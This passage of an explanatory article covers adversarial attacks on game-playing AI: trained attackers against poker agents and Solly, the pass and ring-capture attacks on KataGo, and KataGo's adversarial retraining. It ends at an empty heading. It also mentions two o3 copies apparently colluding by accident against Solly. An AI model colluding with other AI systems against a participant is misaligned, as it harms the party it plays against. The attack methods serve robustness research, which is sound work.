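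Murgoci and colleagues report that the new agent made this gain without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. This is limited evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, since even a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium mix. An agent that adapts to exploit opponents' habits could also lose to an opponent who fakes a habit and then profits from the agent's response. The flawed players in the training set never do this, because each keeps to one strategy.

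## Trained best responses, from small games to AlphaZero

No-limit hold'em is too large to compute a strategy's exact worst case, while Leduc hold'em is so small that a neural network trains repeatedly on the same few hundred decisions. Low exploitability in Leduc is therefore poor evidence about a network that must handle mostly unfamiliar situations. Rudolph and colleagues looked for games of intermediate size and settled on five, with between 6 million and 27 million information sets each. Their software computes an exact best response to any strategy in these games in under two minutes on an ordinary computer.

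### Deep self-play in games with an exact answer

In one of the games, Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players then take turns making higher claims about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one challenges the last claim. The other four games are two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Dark Hex, which are tic-tac-toe and Hex played without seeing the opponent's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Both games have a classical version, in which a player who picks an occupied cell picks again, and an "abrupt" version, in which that player loses the turn.

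Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms: one each from the fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) families; three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent; and regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three runs each, then gave the best five ten new runs each, because the top results among 50 combinations are partly due to luck.

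The three policy-gradient methods did best, with roughly equal results. The CFR-based method was uncompetitive in every game. The double-oracle method also did poorly in most games, although some of its runs found an equilibrium in classical Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. The fictitious-play method and R-NaD matched the policy-gradient methods only in a few cases. Direct matches between the trained agents produced much the same ranking.

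Even so, a policy-gradient agent's exploitability could stay well above zero. To check their version of magnetic mirror descent, Rudolph and colleagues trained it for 10 million steps, as in every run in the comparison. Its exploitability was roughly 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, so an attacker that averages 0.20 wins about 60% of its games if it plays each side half the time. In the same two games, a variant of CFR that gradually discounts old regrets reached an exploitability of 0.0004 and 0.0010 after 512 passes.

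The network was therefore hundreds of times as exploitable as a solution to the same game found by CFR, which is also a form of self-play. CFR works through every information set on each pass. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27 million information sets, so the network cannot visit them all in 10 million steps and has to extrapolate to those it has not seen. Some of the gap is probably due to unfinished training, since preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling after 10 million steps.

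Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled which family of algorithms is best. Four of their games are closely related, they tested only one algorithm from each of the older families, and other settings or longer runs could have changed the ranking. But their comparison weakens the explanation that programs are exploitable because their developers used ordinary self-play instead of a method derived from one with a convergence proof. In these games, an attacker could usually win more against programs trained with such methods than against programs trained with ordinary self-play.

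### One attacker against two copies of Solly

For somewhat larger games, researchers have to train an attacker. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained one against Solly, an agent that plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three secret digits between 1 and 3 and bids on how often a digit appears across all the hands. The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can let it stand or, once, replace it with a higher one. If the final bid is right, the bidder collects one unit from each of the other players. Otherwise, the bidder pays each of them one unit.

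Solly learned by self-play with R-NaD. Dewey and colleagues saved copies of it at different stages of training and trained new attackers against each copy. In the three-player game, the attacker took one seat and two frozen copies of Solly took the others. Against the copy saved after 10,000 training steps, the attacker won about 1.0 unit per round, out of a maximum of 2. Against much later copies, it won about 0.25. The attacker's seat made no material difference, and an attacker with layers four times as wide did no better.

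This fairly directly supports the idea that playing against a copy removes weaknesses. Solly never played against these attackers in training, but the longer it played against itself, the less they could win from it. They could still win something, and a better attacker might win more than 0.25.

The number of players also changes what the figure means. The guarantee that no opponent can exploit equilibrium play holds only for two players. With three, two opponents may do much better by deviating together. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays one unit to each of the others. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy, so an attacker facing two random players wins nothing on average. Now suppose two players secretly pick a side at random before each round and both choose it. Whatever strategy the third player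 uses, they are alone half the time and lose an average of one unit per round.

The 0.25 therefore measures how much one player gains by deviating when the other two play as Solly does, and it does not limit how much two opponents could win from one Solly. Dewey and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they seated Solly with two copies of o3, an OpenAI language model. Per 100 rounds, one copy won 15 units, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. They suspect a subtle form of collusion, because each copy's bids closely reflected its hand and the other copy treated those bids as accurate. Solly could lose this way even if neither copy intended to collude.

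Results from the two-player version of the game are easier to interpret. Over 1,000 hands, a trained attacker won 12 units per 100 hands from Solly (standard error 3), which is a true lower bound on Solly's exploitability. Experienced human players won 4 units per 100 hands, but they played only 100 hands in total and the standard error was 10, so a weakness of the size the attacker found could easily have gone unnoticed.

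### How to train an attacker

Timbers and colleagues first described a more powerful attacker, approximate best response, in 2020 and published a revised paper in 2022. The method combines AlphaZero's learning and search with access to the victim's strategy, which is the main advantage of local best response (LBR), the one-step poker attacker.

The first step is to freeze the victim, as in the test the OpenHoldem paper proposed. The attacker has its own neural network with a policy head and a value head, which learn as AlphaZero's do, but from games against the victim.

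The search itself is different. In a game with hidden information, each simulation starts by sampling what the victim might be holding, with probabilities calculated as in LBR. On the attacker's turns, the search then chooses moves as AlphaZero's does. On the victim's turns, it uses the victim's policy to choose the move. Over many simulations, the value of a position $h$ with the victim to move therefore approaches

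$$V(h) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{victim}}(a \mid h)\, V(ha)$$

where $ha$ is the position after move $a$. In Go and chess, where nothing is hidden, the sampling step drops out.

Using the victim's policy matters because an ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. Suppose the attacker can either play a quiet move with an average result of −0.5 or set a trap that wins (+1) if the victim falls for it and loses (−1) otherwise. An ordinary search values the trap at −1, because a good player would see it, and prefers the quiet move. But if the victim's policy falls for the trap 90% of the time, the trap is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. An attacker that searches with the victim's policy can therefore choose moves that would lose against a better player.

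Exact knowledge of the victim helps the attacker but isn't essential. If the victim is slow to query, the attacker can search with a faster approximation of the victim's policy. If the attacker can see only the victim's moves, it can estimate the probabilities behind them from repeated queries. A bad estimate weakens the attacker, but its winnings are still a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability as long as the final games are against the real victim. The sampling step limits the method to games in which a computer can list everything the opponent might be hiding.

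### Checking the attacker against known answers

A lower bound is more useful if readers can estimate how far it falls below the true value, so Timbers and colleagues tested their method on victims whose exact exploitability they knew or could calculate. The table shows the share of an exact best response's winnings that the trained attacker obtained.

| Victim | Game | Share of the exact value |
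|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | Leduc hold'em | 98% |
| Plays at random | Limit hold'em | 90% |
| Always raises | Limit hold'em | 89% |
| Always calls | Limit hold'em | 97% |
| CFR+ stopped after 10 passes | Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with 4 to 6 cards | 96–100% |
| CFR+ stopped after 10 passes | Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, on small maps | 95–100% |

In limit hold'em, LBR obtained only about 65% of the exact value against the random player. It did slightly better than the trained attacker against the player who always calls, because its calculations assume that the opponent will always call, an assumption the trained attacker did not need. The trained attacker's weakest result outside poker was in chess, where it got only 90% of the maximum against an opponent choosing legal moves at random. Presumably any competent player could win nearly all of those games.

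Timbers and colleagues also used the attacker's progress to distinguish victims with nearly the same exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven passes of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01. The attacker learned to beat the folding player much more easily, which suggests that the CFR+ strategy's weaknesses are harder to find.

A test on the poker program Slumbot was less reassuring. Timbers and colleagues rebuilt its 2016 version as closely as they could, using data files from its developer, and their trained attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it. LBR, a far simpler program, had won 4,020 from the original when LBR only checked and called in the first two rounds. Unless the rebuilt program was much harder to exploit than the original, the trained attacker found less than a third of the weakness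 that LBR had already exposed. Timbers and colleagues attribute LBR's larger winnings to manual tuning for poker, and their attacker did better than the versions of LBR that could bet in every round. But the method's good calibration against random players and unfinished equilibria clearly did not carry over to a strong program in a large game.

### The attack on AlphaZero

In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two agents trained with the AlphaZero method. One learned to predict the final result of each game, as in the original. The other, TD25, trained its value head on estimates from 25 steps later in the game. TD25 was stronger and won about 77% of their games. Both agents used 800 simulations per move.

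The attacker's search used the victim's policy head to predict replies, because repeating those 800 simulations for each prediction would have taken a great deal of computation. Its predictions were therefore wrong wherever the victim's search corrected the policy head's first choice. Even so, the attacker won about 20% of its games against the original version and 40% against TD25. TD25 had won the head-to-head match between the two, so a developer who chose between them by that result would have picked the agent that lost more often to the attacker.

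Timbers and colleagues then changed the attacker's training, starting it against a victim that used one simulation per move and continuing with the same network against victims that used 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. A newly initialized attacker loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it learns little from the results. Against a victim that barely searches, it sometimes wins and can build on what worked. Timbers and colleagues summarize the results as win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues give separate figures for the same results, 90% against the victim without search and 65% against the victim with 800 simulations.

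The lower figure matters more because a Go program is much weaker without search. The victim was a proprietary replica of AlphaZero, so its strength is harder to establish than that of a public program. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The result therefore shows that an attacker could beat a program of professional strength more often than not, but it doesn't show conclusively that an attacker could do the same to a superhuman one.

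The win rate also doesn't show why the attacker won. An attacker trained with the AlphaZero recipe might simply become a better Go player than its victim. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an attacker that beats the victim but loses to players the victim would beat. They chose to attack KataGo, whose code and networks are public and which they could run with enough search to remove any doubt about its strength.

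### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Without the gradual increase in search, the attack on AlphaZero would have looked like a modest success at best. A researcher who stopped at a 20% win rate might have concluded that the victim was fairly robust, when the main obstacle was the attacker's training schedule. The size of the attacker's network, the moves it may use and the length of its training can hide a weakness in the same way. Even if the learning curve is flat, the attacker might soon have found a weakness. A weakness may also exist when a larger network fails to improve the result, as with Solly, because both networks may be missing the same plan.

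A victim that loses 65% of its games to one attacker is exploitable even if ten other attackers never win. Researchers who try several attackers should therefore report the best attacker's result rather than the average.

An attacker's failure to beat a program is stronger evidence that the program has no weakness if the attacker was likely to find one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has a weakness within reach of a modest attack. If the attacker would find such a weakness 90% of the time, its failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would find the weakness only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Tests on small games can justify assuming a high detection rate for those games. Nobody has an exact answer to test against for Go, so the best available check is whether the same attacker, with the same amount of training, has beaten programs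 of similar strength.

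## The attack that beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019 and trained with an improved version of the AlphaZero method. In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues published two attacks on it. The first made KataGo end games too early, and the second captured large groups of stones that KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save them.

### A few rules of Go

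Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it, removing all its stones from the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, and a stone placed in one while the other is open is lost. A group that cannot make two eyes or connect to a living group is usually dead, and players often leave their opponent's dead stones on the board because they can capture them at any time. But if the stones around a dead group have no eyes either, the two sides race to fill each other's liberties, and the dead group survives if it wins the race.

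A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. In the games described here, White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

### Access to the victim

Wang and colleagues trained agents, called adversaries, solely to beat one particular victim whose network was frozen. They could run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but their method did not use its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access to it. During a game, the adversary only places stones and passes, like any other player.

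The victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. Training it had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of running one Nvidia V100 graphics processor). Without search, the network plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move and would be rated about 4,500 at 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. They made these estimates by linking the results of matches between different programs, which assumes that ratings are transitive. Their attacks violate that assumption, but only with opponents trained for the purpose, so the estimates probably still indicate fairly well how KataGo would do against ordinary players.

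### Training by victim-play

In self-play, the program learns from both sides of every game. Wang and colleagues used a method they call victim-play, in which the adversary learns only from its own turns because it is meant to exploit the victim, not imitate it. The adversary's network started with random parameters, because starting from KataGo's would have broken the rule about access and might have produced a slightly better KataGo instead of an agent that looks for weaknesses. The new network was also small, and used about a fiftieth of the computation of the victim's network to evaluate a position.

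Before each move, the adversary's search examines 600 positions. When it is the adversary's turn at a position $x$ in the search, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated result of the continuations tried from $c$ so far, and $\hat{\pi}(x)[c]$ is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives to the move. $S$ measures how much the search has explored from a position. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves that look promising but that the search has explored little.

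Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $S(x)$ is 101. A natural move with a probability of 0.5, an $S$ of 60 and an average result of 0.1 scores about 0.18. An odd move with a probability of 0.05, an $S$ of 4 and an average result of 0.3 scores 0.4, so the search explores the odd move next. KataGo's own search uses much the same rule, but applies it to both players.

On the victim's turns, the adversary's search predicts what the victim will play. The sampled variant draws these replies from the victim's policy head, as in the attack on AlphaZero, and so underestimates a victim that searches. The recursive variant runs the victim's own search each time, which is far more accurate but takes far more computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, each move would take about 2.5 million evaluations. The researchers therefore trained with the sampled variant and kept the recursive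 one for tests.

The adversary also trained on a curriculum of gradually harder victims. Timbers and colleagues had varied only the amount of search, but Wang and colleagues could also use older and weaker KataGo networks, because the project publishes networks from throughout its training. The adversary moved on to a harder victim once it won more than half of its games, or three quarters in the later stages. It could learn from losses too, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end.

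### Winning by passing

The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo have nearly everything else. Then it places a few stones in KataGo's area, where a human would consider them dead, and passes. KataGo loses when it also passes, because that ends the game.

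The adversary wins because of the scoring. Programs cannot discuss which stones are dead, so Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go. Under these rules, a player's stones count as dead only if they lie among opposing groups that would survive even if the opponent passed on every turn. KataGo had not yet made its groups that secure. Suppose the adversary, playing Black, holds a corner worth 90 points and has 5 stray stones elsewhere. KataGo has 70 stones on the board, and the other 196 points are empty and connected. A human would treat the stray stones as dead and give KataGo everything outside the corner, so KataGo would win by about 271 to 90, before adding White's 6.5-point bonus for moving second. But under these rules the stray stones stay on the board. The empty area then touches both colors and counts for neither player, so Black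 wins by 95 to 76.5.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the same results almost perfectly, so a neural network could learn to predict them. KataGo's self-play training probably included too few games like these.

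KataGo lost the game it was trained and configured to play. The Tromp-Taylor version of the rules was the most common in its training, the network receives the rules as input, and the researchers had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass as a human would. Some Go players objected that this was not a real weakness because KataGo would have won under human rules. They are right about human games, but the 2023 post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* calls KataGo's safety under human rules largely a lucky coincidence, since the program has no built-in notion of how people play.

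Search is a more serious limitation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), an early version of the work, reported a win rate above 80% against a victim with nearly superhuman search. When the researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the sampled variant won only 15% of games against a victim with 8 visits. The recursive variant won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and neither variant could beat a victim with 32. The pass attack therefore exploited KataGo's raw network rather than the superhuman program.

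KataGo's network was fragile without search. Wang and colleagues tested a script that plays random moves near the edge of the board. Playing as White, it won 45% of its games against the victim without search. An earlier KataGo network, still the strongest of its size, lost every game to a script that plays random legal moves anywhere. Searching with four visits per move prevented most of these losses.

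The researchers then patched KataGo with a hard-coded rule against passing while it has any legal move outside territory that is completely secure. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play and created a new weakness, because the rule could force it to play into a seki, a position in which whoever plays first in a shared area loses stones there. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version played into the seki and lost by 25.5. The researchers noticed this because another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network, had learned to set up such positions.

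### Capturing a ring

Next, the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program. The adversary initially made so little progress that they considered cancelling the run, according to a team member's comment under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later its win rate began to climb.

This adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, which is a set of connected stones that forms a closed ring. The *Game analysis* page on the project's website covers a typical game in which the patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur on the team, provides the commentary.

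The adversary plays poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. Pelrine agrees that a human in KataGo's position would have a large advantage. On move 20, the adversary begins to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead by normal standards. The adversary's other stones stay close to the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores many of the adversary's moves there.

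On move 74, the adversary starts to use the apparently dead stones. KataGo's stones around them are linking up into a ring, and over more than 100 moves the adversary surrounds that ring from the outside until it is running out of liberties. KataGo could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might find the simple moves needed. But KataGo plays elsewhere, and after the adversary's move 189 the ring can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

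The finished adversary had trained for 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the compute used to train the victim. It used 600 visits per move in all the games below. Wang and colleagues tested it against KataGo with and without the patch, in case the patch had caused the weakness.

| Victim's visits per move | Patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
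| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The researchers could have used less compute if they had accepted a slightly weaker adversary. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of the compute used to train KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The full run took about a million games, under 2% of the number in KataGo's training, but the games required more compute as the curriculum raised the victim's search to 131,072 visits.

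### More search helps, but not enough

The last two rows of the table come from only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at roughly 69% to 91% for one million visits and 58% to 84% for ten million. The victim also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel at ten million visits and 10 at one million, and more threads usually make a program weaker for the same number of visits. The adversary won most games even at these visit counts, but the results don't show precisely how fast its win rate falls as visits increase. Ten million visits would also be impractical as a defence, because each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

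More search could lower the adversary's win rate even if the victim judges rings no better. The victim might happen to build fewer rings, and the adversary's predictions, which ignore the victim's search, become less accurate. Pelrine therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it more search from there. This corrected some of the mistakes. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

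However, these games were against an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary makes its decisive move earlier, so the victim has to search further ahead to detect the threat. With ten million visits, the victim had its last chance to prevent the capture an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Pelrine also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

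The adversary's 82% win rate against the victim with one million visits may understate how vulnerable that victim was, because the adversary made mistakes of its own. Pelrine found that in five of its nine losses, the adversary had reached a winning position and then blundered. With the recursive search, it chose the right move in all five positions, although one required simulating the victim with 100,000 visits. Like the poker attackers' winnings, the adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on how exploitable its victim is.

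### Contradictions in KataGo's evaluations

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the ring has become impossible to save. It can also recover and collapse again. In a game from *Game analysis* against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which the researchers chose at random, the estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250. It was above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

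These estimates conflict. If a 99% forecast is accurate, the chance that it will fall below 1% two moves later is at most about 1%, because otherwise the average of the later forecasts would be below 99%. KataGo's estimate swung between these extremes four times in 22 moves. A sudden rise might just mean that the opponent blundered, but a sudden fall is harder to explain, because a 99% estimate should already allow for good replies.

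The contradiction is clearer in pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues constructed a position with a ring, then broke the ring by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. The swap did not change the score, the liberties, the best next moves or the life or death of any group, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu also reported that in many positions from the attack, the error disappears when the ring is broken, even if the stones inside are still surrounded. KataGo's evaluations therefore contradict one another, and the adversary can exploit this incoherence to win reliably.

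The researchers also looked for the source of the error inside the network. KataGo's network has about 40 successive layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across almost the whole board between positions with a ring and the same positions with the ring broken. There was no comparable difference in earlier layers. In a control pair where the ring was already broken, a similar small change had no such effect. The same channels differed between the victim and a later KataGo network that had trained on positions from the attack. These channels clearly respond to rings, but the researchers did not test whether altering them would correct KataGo's evaluation, and the error may begin in an earlier layer.

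In a comment on *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, Wu proposed an explanation for the error. He describes two ways a network could learn to count a group's liberties. It could count each empty point next to the group once, or it could start at one stone and add up the liberties of neighbouring stones, moving along the group without turning back. The second method works on a group that branches like a tree, because the count stops at the end of every branch, but on a ring it can keep going around and count the same liberties again. If a ring has five liberties and the count goes around twice, the total is ten, and a group in danger of capture looks safe. Counting eyes this way would cause an even worse error, because one eye counted twice looks like two, and a group with two eyes can't be captured.

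Rings are rare in normal play, so Wu argues that self-play produces very little data to distinguish the two methods. The network may learn whichever is easier, and playing against a copy that counts the same way is unlikely to expose the error. This explanation fits the experiments with broken rings, but nobody has yet found the counting procedure in the network. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a later program built on a transformer, a different type of network, was also vulnerable to the attack. This suggests that the fault is not specific to convolution, the operation KataGo's network uses to combine information from neighbouring points.

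### The adversary loses to beginners

The adversaries beat KataGo despite being weak Go players. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, played two games against the ring-capturing adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. He also won both his games against the pass adversary, each by more than 250 points. The researchers let the public play the ring-capturing adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

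KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, and beginners can beat the adversary, yet the adversary beats KataGo. The adversary may have lost to humans partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played them. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because even against KataGo the adversary beat strong networks from late in training but did poorly against a much weaker one from early on. Pelrine's study of games from the middle of the adversary's training suggests why. When the weak network was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

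### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs trained by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players would hardly ever beat either program, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

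A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* who had watched many of the games said that the other programs make similar errors in the final positions. Those positions are harder to reach against them because, when several moves seem about equally good, different programs choose different ones, and some of these disrupt the adversary's plan by accident. The adversary had learned to rely on KataGo's habits. Even after reaching a winning position, it often made blunders that KataGo was unlikely to punish but that another program might.

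Pelrine showed that a person can exploit the same weakness much more flexibly. He is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to a report carried by the American Go Association. He studied the adversary's games, then played without help from a computer. He built a small group and let the program surround it, then surrounded the resulting ring and made its capture certain before the program defended. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

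He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available there. *Human games* reports that he also captured a ring in the remaining game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone start would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine built his small group inside an existing ring of the program's stones, and his own encirclement of that ring had many gaps. The program could easily have made the ring safe or captured some of the stones around it, but it did neither and lost the whole ring. Other players have since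 used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Although many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse their games, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Wu and others already knew that Go programs misjudged rings, but they didn't know that an opponent could produce them in game after game. A strong amateur could then learn the method from the adversary's game records.

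## KataGo's defence: training on positions from the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. For this he drew on the same games from which Pelrine had learned to beat KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) calls this method positional adversarial training. The training soon stopped the original adversary, but new adversaries later beat networks trained this way.

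### Starting games with the ring on the board

A seeded game starts with a ring already on the board, so neither copy has to create one through its own play. The game then continues like any other self-play game, and its result is used to correct the value head. If the network gave the ring's owner a 99% chance of winning and the ring is then captured, the large error produces a large correction.

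Wu had already used seeding to correct an early weakness in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that seldom come up otherwise. At first, only 0.08% of games started from ring positions, which Wu had written by hand to match the original adversary's strategy. As online players found other kinds of ring, the collection grew, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

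At a rate of 0.08%, only about 4,000 games would have started from a ring between the last network without seeded rings and a network from May 2023. By Tseng and colleagues' figures, KataGo's training run added about 266 million rows of data in that period. The totals on KataGo's training site work out at about 50 rows per game, which gives some 5 million games. By comparison, the adversary had played about a million games in its own training.

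Early in this training, Wu wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the newest network understood rings much better, but mostly in positions only a few moves from the final capture. The learning would need more rounds of training to spread back to earlier positions. For example, if the network can recognise a doomed ring three moves before its capture, a search that starts five moves before the capture can reach such a position and detect the danger in time to defend. The next network learns to choose the defensive move with less search, and the process repeats from further back. In the meantime, an opponent can still win by making the capture unavoidable before the network detects the danger, so Wu thought the network was probably still quite exploitable.

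### The May 2023 network

The project's page *Early adversarial training* reports tests on the May 2023 network, which had trained on seeded games for five months. Playing without search, it won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original adversary. The older network had lost every game under the same conditions. Tseng and colleagues report that seeded training produced a network that never lost to the original adversary.

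Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the May 2023 network. After about 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against a victim with 4,096 visits per move. It also won 7 of 40 games (17.5%) against a victim with 100,000 visits, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Their location should not have mattered if the network had learned to judge rings in general.

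### Two more rounds

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. It had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, measured by the data generated since seeding began. They took the adversary that had beaten the May network and trained it against successive KataGo releases for several months. The resulting adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits.

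The page *Positional adversarial training* describes one of the adversary's wins against the December network with 65,536 visits. The adversary stakes out a group in the centre, and by move 98 KataGo has loosely encircled it. At move 122 the inside group forms a particular shape with two cutting points, which this adversary creates in nearly every game. KataGo could last have saved the ring at move 210, and it loses the ring seven moves later. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded games left fewer attacks that worked, which pushed the adversary towards a narrower plan.

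In February 2024, after the researchers had disclosed their attacks, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the seeded set. By May 2024, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary from the May 2023 attack and trained it against the May 2024 network. They used 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network, and stopped while the win rate was still rising. The new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

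This adversary builds bigger, more oblong rings. In one typical win, it spends over 100 moves on a large, open group and on stray moves elsewhere before it focuses on surrounding KataGo's stones. It also connects its surrounding stones to give them plenty of liberties, so KataGo would have to look further ahead to notice the threat in time. KataGo completes the ring on move 198, and that move also makes the ring impossible to save.

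The table lists the main results against the hardened networks. The training column excludes the training of the earlier adversary from which each new adversary started.

| KataGo network | Adversary's plan | Further training (GPU-days) | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring at the middle of a side | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Ring at the middle of a side | 1,155 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
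| December 2023 | Ring around a fixed inside shape | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring around a fixed inside shape | 1,098 | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 293 | 65,536 | 56% |

At 4,096 visits, the ring adversaries' win rate rose from 47% to 65% to 75% as KataGo received more adversarial training. Each figure comes from a different adversary, so the rise does not mean that the training made KataGo easier to exploit. A better adversary might have won more games against the earlier networks. The large-ring adversary did so against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to large rings before the February 2024 repair, but the previous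 adversary had not exploited this weakness.

The defence had some effect, since no attack on a hardened network matched the original adversary's win rate of 97% at 4,096 visits or 72% at ten million. But even counting the compute used to train their predecessors, the ring adversaries in the table took only 9% to 13% of the compute used to train their victims. (These shares use Tseng and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's training compute, which are higher than those Wang and colleagues used.) The victims also needed more search to beat the strongest ring adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves.

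Pelrine learned to carry out both of the newer ring attacks himself against the December network. The one with the fixed inside shape took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He succeeded when his final threat against the ring also made a valuable capture elsewhere, a move any player might make without intending to attack the ring. He won with the large ring on his third attempt, against a victim with 4,096 visits. An amateur defending against any of these attacks could capture the small group inside the ring first, since it has few liberties and no way to escape.

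### Giving away two stones

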